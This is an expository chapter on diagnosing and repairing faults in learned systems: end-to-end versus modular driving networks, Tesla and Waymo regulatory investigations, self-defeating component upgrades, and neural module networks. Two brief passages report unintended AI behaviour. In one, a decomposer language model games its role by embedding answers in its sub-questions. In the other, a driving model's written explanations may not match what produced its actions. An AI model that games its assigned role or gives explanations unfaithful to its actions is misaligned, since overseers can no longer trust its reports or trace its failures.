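Investigators could follow the Tempe crash stage by stage because Uber's software passed each object's class, position and predicted path from one module to the next. An end-to-end driving system replaces most of those stages with one trained network. The network takes in camera images, usually along with the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left", and outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the car to reach over the next few seconds. A simple controller then steers and brakes to follow the trajectory.

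The idea of driving with one network dates from the 1980s. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered a vehicle using a camera image of 30 × 32 pixels and a coarse grid of laser distances. It had 29 units in its middle layer and 46 output units, which together indicated how sharply to turn. Today's driving networks can have billions of weights.

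### The case for a single network

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that fixed interfaces discard information. As Kapse notes, a perception module typically passes the planner only a box and a class label for each object. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes with about the same free space ahead of the car: a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, and a street beside a school that has just let out, where a school bus is waiting and children are likely to step out between parked cars. A planner that receives only a map of free space would drive at the same speed in both. Engineers could add a field for "school letting out", but they would have to think of every such field in advance.

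Another argument for end-to-end training is that the part of the network that processes images learns what matters for driving. A team that tunes a detector separately might score it by the share of objects it finds, so that missing a parked car behind a fence counts as much as missing a child at the kerb. End-to-end training instead adjusts the weights that process the image to reduce error in the trajectory.

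Supporters also say that data can fix mistakes. If the car handles roundabouts badly, the company collects more examples of roundabouts and retrains, and nobody has to find the faulty rule. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, criticise this process as expensive rounds of collecting data and retraining "guided mainly by best guesses". Retraining can also change behaviour that was fine before, as the spillover in Atari-playing networks showed, so the company has to test everything else again after each fix.

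### How small errors add up

Most end-to-end systems first learn to imitate recorded human driving. Each recorded moment is a training example with its own right answer, so training does not require assigning credit over many decisions. That problem returns when the network drives, because its actions determine what it sees next. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it gets an image that is rare in recordings of careful drivers, so it has had little practice at choosing the next action.

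Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the network chooses a different action from the expert's, averaged over situations from the expert's own drives. Let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a drive. Then

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

There are T chances to make the first mistake, which gives one factor of T, and a mistake can spoil every step that follows, which gives the other.

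With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, or ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10, a tenth of the largest possible total. If a network errs with probability 0.001 at each step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If every step costs 1 from its first error onward, the average cost over all drives is about 4.9, roughly half the bound. If each error instead cost 1 and the car then recovered, the average would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

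Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a training method, DAgger, that gets close to the smaller figure. The network drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken, and the network trains on the new and old labels together. After several rounds, the training data include the network's own mistakes and how to recover from them. The extra cost is then about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the network reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When u is small, this is the Tε of the example. In a racing game, a program trained only on demonstrations kept falling off the track however many laps it had seen, while one trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

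Asking people for the right steering angle is awkward when they are not driving. Nvidia's engineers found an easier way to get corrections for a 2016 test car by mounting extra cameras to the left and right of the main one. An image from the left camera looks as if the car has drifted left, so they paired it with a steering angle that would bring the car back.

For over a decade, researchers took T² to be the price of pure imitation. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic in an important case. The older analysis holds ε fixed as drives get longer. But a drive twice as long also gives the network twice as many examples, and if the same network makes every decision, its error per decision can fall by half. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that the extra cost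 is at most about

R × log|Π| / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of different policies that training could choose between, and R is the largest possible cost of a whole drive. If every step can cost 1, R equals T and the cost grows in proportion to T. If only a crash counts, and it costs 1 whenever it happens, the length of the drive drops out altogether.

In the worked example, doubling T to 200 with ε fixed would raise the bound from 10 to 40. If ε also halved to 0.0005, the bound would rise only to 20. Foster and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the policies, corrective data cannot improve on this in the worst case. Their proof assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert's exactly. A human driver who brakes at the sound of a siren violates that assumption if the network has only cameras. Human drivers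 also vary from day to day, and the guarantee is weaker for inconsistent experts.

The revision does not make failures easier to trace. When a car drifts for several seconds and then crashes, its last decisions may look worst only because the network made them in unfamiliar situations. The first mistake might be a small steering error that nobody would notice in the log.

### How much data the middle stages save

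A mathematical argument also supports keeping separate stages. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua (2016) constructed cases where a system that learns only from final actions needs exponentially more examples than one that also learns from labels for meaningful intermediate steps. Both worked at Mobileye, which sells driving systems with separate stages.

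A toy example shows one way this can happen. Suppose an image shows ten independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and a car should brake when an odd number of them are true. Someone who knows nine of the facts still has only a 50% chance of predicting the correct action, so a network trained only on the correct action gains nothing from learning to detect nine or fewer. With a label for each fact, the network can learn ten detectors separately, and one line of code can compute the action from their outputs.

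No traffic rule works like this. On real roads, recognising a red light improves driving even if the network recognises nothing else, so learning from actions alone gives useful feedback much earlier. The result proves that the saving can be enormous in some tasks, but not how large it is in driving. The labels also cost money, whereas every human drive supplies actions for free.

### One trained system with readable outputs

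Many recent designs keep the stages but train them together. The best-known research example is UniAD, which Yihan Hu, Jiazhi Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. It has components for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion, predicting which areas other road users will occupy, and planning. Each of the first four learns from its own labels, and training also adjusts all four to reduce error in the planned path. Hu and colleagues got their best planning results when the system predicted both motion and occupancy.

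Engineers can display UniAD's tracked objects and forecasts much as they could read Uber's log. But UniAD's components pass one another long lists of numbers, and the boxes on the screen translate only part of what those lists contain. If the box for a pedestrian is in the wrong place, tracking is the likely source of the error. If the box is right and the planned path still goes through her, the fault could be in the planner or in numbers that the box doesn't show. This design keeps more information than Uber's did, but its interfaces are harder to check.

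The companies have settled at different points between one network and many modules:

- Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One encoder combines the sensor data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model handles rare scenes that need more interpretation. A decoder uses both to predict other road users, map the road and propose trajectories. The parts exchange learned lists of numbers as well as explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer checks each trajectory.
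- Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (2024) announced a single end-to-end network for city streets, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, argued in 2025 that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define. He added that the network can also output readable items such as occupied space and traffic signals.
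- Wayve, a British company, argued for learned driving in *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021). Its LINGO-2 model (2024) drives and produces a spoken-style commentary on what it is doing.
- Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short explanation before producing a trajectory. For production cars, Nvidia runs an end-to-end system alongside a conventional one that acts as a safety check.

A written explanation is easier to read than a list of numbers, but it may not describe what produced the trajectory. Nvidia's researchers gave Alpamayo-R1 extra training to make its explanations agree with its actions, which would have been unnecessary if the two already agreed.

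### Switching off three units in a driving network

Motzkus and Bernhard looked for readable parts inside driving networks that other teams had trained. They mainly studied GTRS, which rates a large set of candidate trajectories and picks the best. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each criterion, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

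Just before these heads, GTRS summarises each candidate as a list of numbers x. A single number in such a list usually responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, an add-on network that re-expresses x as a list z in which only a few entries are active:

x ≈ Dz

D is a fixed table that converts z back into x. The researchers chose a version with 256 entries, or units, and at most 64 could be active at once. To work out what a unit responds to, they looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly and the parts of the image that contributed. Some units responded to a car ahead, and one to yellow road markings at left turns.

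To measure what a unit does, they replaced its value with its average over the data and recorded how far each head's score moved:

effect of unit i on head h = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with z_i set to its mean)|

Nobody reported this kind of intervention for KataGo's channels at layer 26. In the driving network, it showed, for example, that units for a car ahead strongly affect the traffic-light score. A stopped car often means a red light, so the network had learned a shortcut that will sometimes be wrong. In a second network, iPad, removing the rear camera changed none of the units, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore it.

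For the repair, the team set three units to zero in every scene and measured the driving again on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives.

| Measure | Before | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Switching off the three units improved results on this benchmark without retraining, but the repair relied less on explanation than the method's name suggests. The team picked one unit because it had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. The paper never names the concept that any of the three represents, so an engineer would know that switching them off helps, but not what the network had been getting wrong.

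Some of the gain may also have little to do with these units. Adding the autoencoder with nothing switched off lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, because its copy of x is imperfect. Other versions of the same autoencoder scored from 0.418 to 0.552, again with nothing switched off. The repaired network beats all of these, but it beats the best by only 0.04. Switching off other sets of three units to see how often the score rose would have been a useful check.

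This was not a local repair by the definition used for the eight-part machine. The three units are off in every scene, so the car now tends to choose cautious trajectories even where the bolder one was safe. Progress fell by about 16 per cent.

### What regulators learned about Tesla's crashes

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road throughout. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 into crashes in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the results up to March 2026. It covers nine crashes, one fatal, and about 2.4 million vehicles.

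In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect that its cameras' visibility was poor, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had started work on a better visibility detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that, if the cars had had the update, it "may have affected" three of the nine crashes but not the other six.

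The visibility detector is a separate component, so the regulator could ask about it separately. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for the same details on two versions of the detector: the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the threshold for a warning, and the counts of correct and false alarms. An engineer could use the answers to test the detector alone. For the driving itself, NHTSA asked for video and for pictures of the planned path, which show what FSD was about to do but not why.

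The letter also asks how Tesla defines "regressions", a term that appears often in its internal documents. In software, a regression usually means a change has broken something that used to work, so Tesla's regression figures could show how local its repairs have been.

A second investigation concerns traffic violations. In October 2025 NHTSA listed 58 incidents in which Teslas using FSD reportedly broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. The incidents involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) set out to assess whether FSD can detect signals and signs accurately and whether it responds to them properly. In Uber's system, the log would have immediately shown whether detection or response had failed. A single network might detect a red light correctly and still produce a trajectory through it,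 and the trajectory alone would not show which of the two had failed.

Some causes are easy to trace without looking inside the network. In June 2026, a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame* (Condon, 2026) reports that NTSB investigators found from pedal data that he had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

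### Causes that are withheld

In October 2025 two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that driver assistance was on. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information. The Dutch regulator that approved FSD in April 2026 also sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. In November *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal US crashes with one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems on, and redactions in the federal records again limited what the public could learn.

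The redactions hide whether Tesla found a cause for these crashes. It may have found a simple one, such as a false alarm from one component, or it may have found nothing. NHTSA may know why a car stopped even though the public does not, because the rules attached to its July letter require a company that wants confidentiality to submit a complete version as well as the redacted one. These crashes are therefore not evidence that end-to-end networks are impossible to diagnose, or that Tesla can diagnose them.

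Missing records are a separate obstacle. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all the relevant crashes, and the regulator thinks some went uncounted. Better record-keeping would solve that without any advance in understanding networks. To properly test whether a network can be diagnosed, investigators would need its weights, the sensor data from the crash and the freedom to rerun the network with parts changed. No published investigation of a Tesla crash has had all three.

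### Waymo's fix for stopped school buses

Regulators received a much clearer explanation for a fault in Waymo's cars. US drivers must stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, traces the fault to two parts of the software.

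Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off because the software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature had not caused this problem before, and the fault appeared only when it was combined with the new prediction method.

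Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The record identifies the deciding step, the responsible components and a specific repair, although it is the company's own account.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the software update was complete. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports one case in Austin on 1 December, two weeks later, and GovTech quotes the school district as saying the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

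One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no. The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update could have worked perfectly without preventing this. The question also shows that the car's software was uncertain about the bus, and Waymo's design let one person's wrong answer override that uncertainty.

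In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

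These two statements allow a rough estimate. The first known incident came eight weeks before the update was complete, and March ended 19 weeks after it. If nearly all the later incidents fell within those 19 weeks, and they outnumber the earlier ones, the weekly rate fell by no more than about 60 per cent. Citations are an imperfect guide to incidents, so the true fall could be larger. Even so, a repair that removed the main cause should have reduced the rate further. Either the update did not fully work, or the interaction that Waymo found was only one of several causes of its cars passing buses.

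Later changes may have fixed the remaining faults, since going a spring and an autumn term without citations is unlikely to be luck. But similar faults have appeared elsewhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles at the end of November 2026. One recall was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that stopped when a police officer signalled them to but did not stay stopped.

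## When repairing one learned component makes the whole system worse

Waymo's school-bus fault came from combining a new prediction method with an older feature, and any machine can fail because its parts work badly together. Learned components add a further risk, because a component often trains on the output of earlier components and can come to depend on their mistakes. If an engineer then corrects those mistakes, the whole system may get worse.

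### Three learned parts that write captions

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how repairing single components would affect a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector picks words that fit the photograph from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gives each a score. A language model turns the list into 500 likely captions without access to the photograph. A reranker then compares captions with the photograph and picks one.

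Building a better component just to see whether it helps is expensive, so the team paid crowdsourcing workers to imitate one. The workers corrected the detector's word list, removed captions that made no sense or read badly, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The team fed the corrections back into the system, ran the remaining components, and had workers rate the resulting captions for 1,000 photographs.

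| Component that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

On average, the repairs had nearly independent effects. Correcting the detector, language model and reranker separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, and correcting all three together gained 29.1. Correcting the reranker gained the most, although the designers had assumed that the detector was a better place to start. Because the reranker comes last, no later component can spoil a correction to it.

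When workers corrected the activities by fixing the verbs on the list, the number of satisfactory captions fell by seven in 1,000. A drop that small could be chance, but more accurate verbs should have produced a gain. The language model often couldn't use them, and wrote phrases such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting objects sometimes made captions worse too. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After the list was corrected, the caption got worse and mentioned a person, because the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely.

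### When blame has no single answer

Another caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector listed the word with a score of 0.57, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the low score. A different output from any of these components might have prevented the error, much as any of several safeguards could have prevented the Tempe crash.

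Testing each component alone doesn't show which one was at fault, because the language model's task depends on the words it receives. It may do well on perfect lists, but the detector rarely supplies them. If a list includes a doubtful "blender", using the word is right only if the photograph shows a blender, which the language model can't check. Whether it made an error depends on how far the designers meant it to guard against the detector's mistakes. Nushi and colleagues point out that the boundaries between such responsibilities are often unclear.

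Measuring the effect of repairs avoids having to decide which component is at fault, but it may not show how much credit each repair deserves. Suppose repairing either the detector or the language model alone would fix no captions, but repairing both would fix 20. Whichever repair comes second then appears to fix all 20, so any split of the credit between the two components is a convention.

### A bias and its correction

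A successful repair can do harm. Suppose one learned part of a driving system estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. Its estimates are 3 metres too long on average, with a further random error of about 1 metre. A second part converts these estimates into the distance that the brakes use. It was trained on recorded drives where the true distance was known, so it has learned to subtract 3 metres.

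Let b be the bias in the readings, c the amount the second part subtracts, and s the size of the random error. The average squared errors are

camera error = b² + s²

system error = (b − c)² + s²

| Situation | b | c | Camera error | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Half the bias removed | 1.5 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| All the bias removed | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
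| Second part retrained as well | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the bias cuts the camera part's own error to a tenth but makes the system's error ten times larger. Even perfect readings, with no random error, would leave the system error at 9. An engineer who tested the camera part by substituting perfect readings would wrongly conclude that its readings had been fine.

Retraining the second part brings the system error back to its starting value of 1. The bias had added nothing to that error once the second part had learned to cancel it. The second part can't predict random error, so halving s to 0.5 would cut the system error from 1 to 0.25 without retraining. A repair risks making the whole system worse when it removes an error regular enough for a later component to have learned to cancel.

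Sculley, Holt and colleagues, drawing on their experience at Google, warn of this case in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A model that consumes a badly calibrated signal has probably been fitted to the miscalibration, so silently correcting the signal will disturb the model. They call the general principle "changing anything changes everything". If the values of one input change, training may give different weights to all the others. The principle also applies to changes in training settings or the choice of data.

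Suppose a model estimates the temperature from two thermometers with independent errors of about 2 degrees each. The best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If an engineer replaces one thermometer with another whose error is 1 degree, the best weights become 0.8 for the new thermometer and 0.2 for the unchanged one. The replacement reduces the average squared error from 2 to 1.25 even with the old weights, and to 0.8 with the new ones. "Changes everything" therefore doesn't mean "makes everything worse", and Sculley and colleagues don't measure how often a change does harm. They do describe an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system less accurate. A system can reach this state when teams keep adding models that correct the output of earlier models.

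### Improvements that do harm even after retraining

Retraining solved the problem in the distance example. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, reserve the term self-defeating improvement for cases where it doesn't. An engineer replaces a component v with v′, which does better on v's own test, and then retrains every component that depends on it. The improvement is self-defeating if some later component w, now retrained as w′, still does worse than before:

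error(v′) ≤ error(v), but error(w′) > error(w)

To find the causes, they split the final error into parts. Let L(w, v) be the error of the system made of v and w, and L* the lowest error that any system could achieve. Let w† be the best conceivable model to place after v, and w_H the best model of the type the engineers have chosen. Then

L(w, v) − L* = [L(w†, v) − L*] + [L(w_H, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w_H, v)]

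The first bracketed term is the upstream error, which grows when v′ discards information that w needs. A network might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs almost identically, but a later model that uses those representations to identify breeds would then do much worse. *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026) cites several studies of a similar problem in speech software, where cleaning up a recording made automatic transcription less accurate.

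The middle bracket, the approximation error, grows when the chosen type of model is too simple to use the better input. For example, more accurate positions for a set of points may make the true boundary between two classes curved, and a model limited to straight lines can't fit it. The last bracket, the estimation error, grows when a suitable model exists but there is too little training data to find it.

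Improving one of two components that feed the same model can also make them less useful together. Imagine two pedestrian detectors that never raise false alarms. One finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, and the other finds 70, including the 20 that the first misses, so together they find all 100. If engineers replace the weaker detector with one that finds the same 80 as the first, the component improves from 70 to 80, but the system drops from 100 to 80. Retraining the model that combines them can't recover the 20 pedestrians that neither detector now finds.

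### Cars and pedestrians in stereo images

Wu and colleagues produced self-defeating improvements in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side photograph a street. A network estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the two images, and a formula converts this into depth:

depth = C / disparity

where C depends on the cameras. If C is 400, misreading a disparity of 40 pixels as 39 moves an object from 10 metres away to 10.3, while misreading 8 as 7 moves it from 50 metres to 57. Separate networks then use the resulting three-dimensional map to find cars and pedestrians.

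The original disparity network was trained to reduce errors in depth, and its replacement was trained to reduce errors in disparity. The chosen test was average disparity error, and the replacement did better, with 1.21 against the original's 1.28. The team retrained two kinds of detector, P-RCNN and F-PTNET, on each network's output. Average precision, a score out of 100, rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false detections.

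| Detector and task | With original network | With improved network |
|---|---|---|
| P-RCNN, cars | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| F-PTNET, cars | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| P-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| F-PTNET, pedestrians | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| P-RCNN, trained on nearby pedestrians only | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| F-PTNET, trained on nearby pedestrians only | 44.1 | 46.1 |

For cars, the likely cause is upstream error, because the new network was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most cars are. The drops are about one point, and the results table gives no error ranges, so random variation in training could account for part of them.

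The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new network was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and this seems to have interfered with learning what a pedestrian looks like. When the team removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new network helped both detectors. However, P-RCNN only reached 34.2, about the same as the 34.4 it scored with the original network and all the training data. Training without distant pedestrians also probably makes a detector worse at finding them.

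The disparity network arguably wasn't improved, since its test gave too little weight to distant points. Perfect disparities raised every detector's score by 18 to 28 points, so a large enough improvement upstream does help. However, most real repairs are partial and trade one kind of error for another. A component's own test can't show whether that trade helps the system unless it weights errors by their effect on later components.

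### Pipelines of language models

Many systems now combine several calls to language models, and developers often try to improve them by switching to a newer model. According to *MuninAI* (2026), tests on the AstaBench benchmark showed that a frontier model modestly improved a generic agent but lowered the scores of several specialised agents. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.0 got 22.6 per cent of the judgements wrong that Qwen 2.5 had got right. Losses were much smaller in *Prompt Migration* (2025), where a company's search prompts passed every test with the GPT-4 version they were written for, 98 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent with GPT-4.5.

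Sometimes the new model's answers are just as good but come in a different form. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a model change that lowered an instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under loose scoring. A person might not notice the difference, but a later program that expects a fixed format could fail.

A better component can also leave behind errors that are harder for the next one to handle. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a language model answers questions using passages found by a search. Adding a reranker improved the search, but the irrelevant passages that still reached the top were more likely to mislead the language model. They didn't find that the reranker made the whole system worse.

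*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) argues that the component that contributes most to failures can be the worst one to repair. Yoon and Kim studied a customer-service agent with a query rewriter, a planner, a router that chooses which tool to use, and a response generator. They replaced each module's output with a stronger model's and found that the router contributed most to failures. They then added five corrected examples to one module's prompt at a time. With GPT-4o mini, examples for the router raised the average failure score from 3.69 to 3.93, while examples for the rewriter lowered it to 3.50.

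Yoon and Kim's figures support the explanation that the examples made the router itself worse, which is simpler than their own suggestion that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors. The router's first choice of tool matched the stronger model's in 33.3 per cent of tasks, down from 37.8, and with Qwen3-32b the figure fell from 44.9 to 24.5. Directly inserting the stronger model's choices lowered the failure score by 2.0, so a successful repair would apparently have helped.

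There is also good evidence that replacing single modules can work. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, chose the best available model for each module in turn and gained 5 to 70 per cent in accuracy over using one model throughout. One of their systems finds a numbered arithmetic question in a large table and then solves it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was perfect at finding the question and Gemini 1.5 Pro at solving it, and the combination got every answer right. They found that better modules often made a better system, but noted that this doesn't always hold. In the table task, the first module passes on only a short question, which is either the right one or not, so the solver has little to compensate for. The premise that separable parts can be repaired locally is safest in systems like this.

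### What the remedies cost

**Retraining later components** lets them adapt to the repair, but it means changing every component that depends on the repaired one. Wu and colleagues note that a component can have thousands of dependents, some of which may belong to outside companies. Sculley and colleagues add that teams often use a model's output without telling its owners, who then can't know what to retrain.

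Training all the components together avoids some of these conflicts but can erase the division of labour. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a system in which one language model splits a question into smaller ones for a second model to answer. Accuracy rose, but largely because the first model had started embedding the answer in the smaller questions. When the first model was penalised for departing from its assigned role, 86 per cent of the gain disappeared. Without that penalty, an engineer who later repaired the second model would have been working on a component that no longer did much of the reasoning.

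**Interface contracts** specify what a component may pass on, such as a format, a range of values or a limit on average bias. In the distance example, if a contract had required unbiased readings from the start, the second part would have had no bias to cancel. Engineers can also use contracts to screen replacements. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), compatibility checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 sound ones.

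A narrow interface can discard information that later components need. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, gave maths problems to a four-stage pipeline in which each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In this pipeline, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 55.5 per cent when every stage could also see the original problem and 79.5 per cent in a single call with no stages. Much of the loss came from instructing one stage to pass on only the quantities and the question. In a three-stage version, telling that stage to also keep the relationships between the quantities cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.

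The same experiments show that a repair in the wrong place can do harm. Bu and colleagues tried to repair a pipeline that lost information at one interface by showing the original problem to a single stage. Accuracy improved substantially when that stage came just after the interface. When it came just before, all seven models scored 0.5 to 7 points lower than with no repair, although only three of the seven did worse on a second set of problems.

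**Keeping the old version** of a component for its existing users is the most local option. Sculley and colleagues recommend it until engineers have checked the new version thoroughly. But in the meantime, those users don't benefit from the repair, and someone has to maintain both versions.

**Testing the whole system** after each repair detects harm wherever it appears, but it means that even a local change requires a full retest. The full set of corrections and ratings for the captioning system cost $1,850 for 1,000 photographs. Language models add random variation, so one run per test is often not enough. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* cites measurements in which single runs missed 42 per cent of the test items whose results had reliably changed. Testing combinations of repairs adds more work, because ten components with one possible repair each give 1,024 versions of the system to compare.

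## Networks built with named parts that a person can correct

Neural module networks and concept bottleneck models extend the idea of an interface contract to a whole network. Neural module networks have named components, and concept bottleneck models have named intermediate values. Both research designs test whether interpretable parts let people trace and repair failures.

### A network assembled to fit each question

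Neural module networks answer questions about pictures. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) trained small networks, called modules, that a program combines differently for each question. "Where is the dog?" and "What colour is the dog?" both require finding a dog, so they can use the same module for that step.

Take "Is there a red shape above a circle?" A grammar parser works out the structure of the question, and fixed rules turn that structure into a layout of five modules:

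1. One module produces a heat map of the picture, with high values wherever there is something red.
2. Another produces a heat map of the circles.
3. A module for "above" takes the circle map and moves its high values upwards.
4. A module for "and" compares this map with the red one and keeps the places that are high in both.
5. The last module checks whether anything remains and answers yes or no.

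Later versions, such as *Learning to Reason* (2017), call the module that locates things "find". If the answer is wrong, an engineer can look in turn at each heat map passed between modules.

On artificial pictures of coloured shapes, the modular network answered 90.6 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 65.3 per cent for an ordinary network. When trained without the longest questions, it still got 89.7 per cent of those right, so the modules worked in combinations they had not trained in. On real photographs, the modules alone got 42.7 per cent of answers right, which rose to 54.8 per cent when they were combined with an ordinary network that read the question. That network can guess that a bear is brown whatever the modules find, so the more accurate version could bypass its modules.

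### Whether a module does the job in its name

Training adjusts all the modules together to get the final answer right, but it does not require the module called "find dogs" to find dogs. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how often modules do the job in their name, a property they call faithfulness.

Their networks judged whether a sentence was true of a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the layout counts the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts those, and checks whether the two numbers match. In one example the network correctly answered "false", although its find module had missed one of the dogs. The find module was apparently doing some of the filtering itself.

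To measure faithfulness, annotators drew boxes around what each module should have marked in 536 examples. The score rises when a module marks the right objects and falls when it misses some or marks wrong ones. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the network could choose only from a set of ready-made boxes.

| Network | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
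| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Small counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module, words out of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counting module, practice with known boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counting module with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counting module received the picture's features, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. The small counting module has fewer than 300 weights and receives only the boxes and the probabilities that earlier modules gave them. When the network represents words in context, its representation of "car" in "red car" also contains "red", so the find module can look for red cars and leave the filter module nothing to do. Representing each word without its context removes this shortcut. The training with known boxes gave the find and filter modules their own correct answers to learn from, taken from a different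 collection of pictures.

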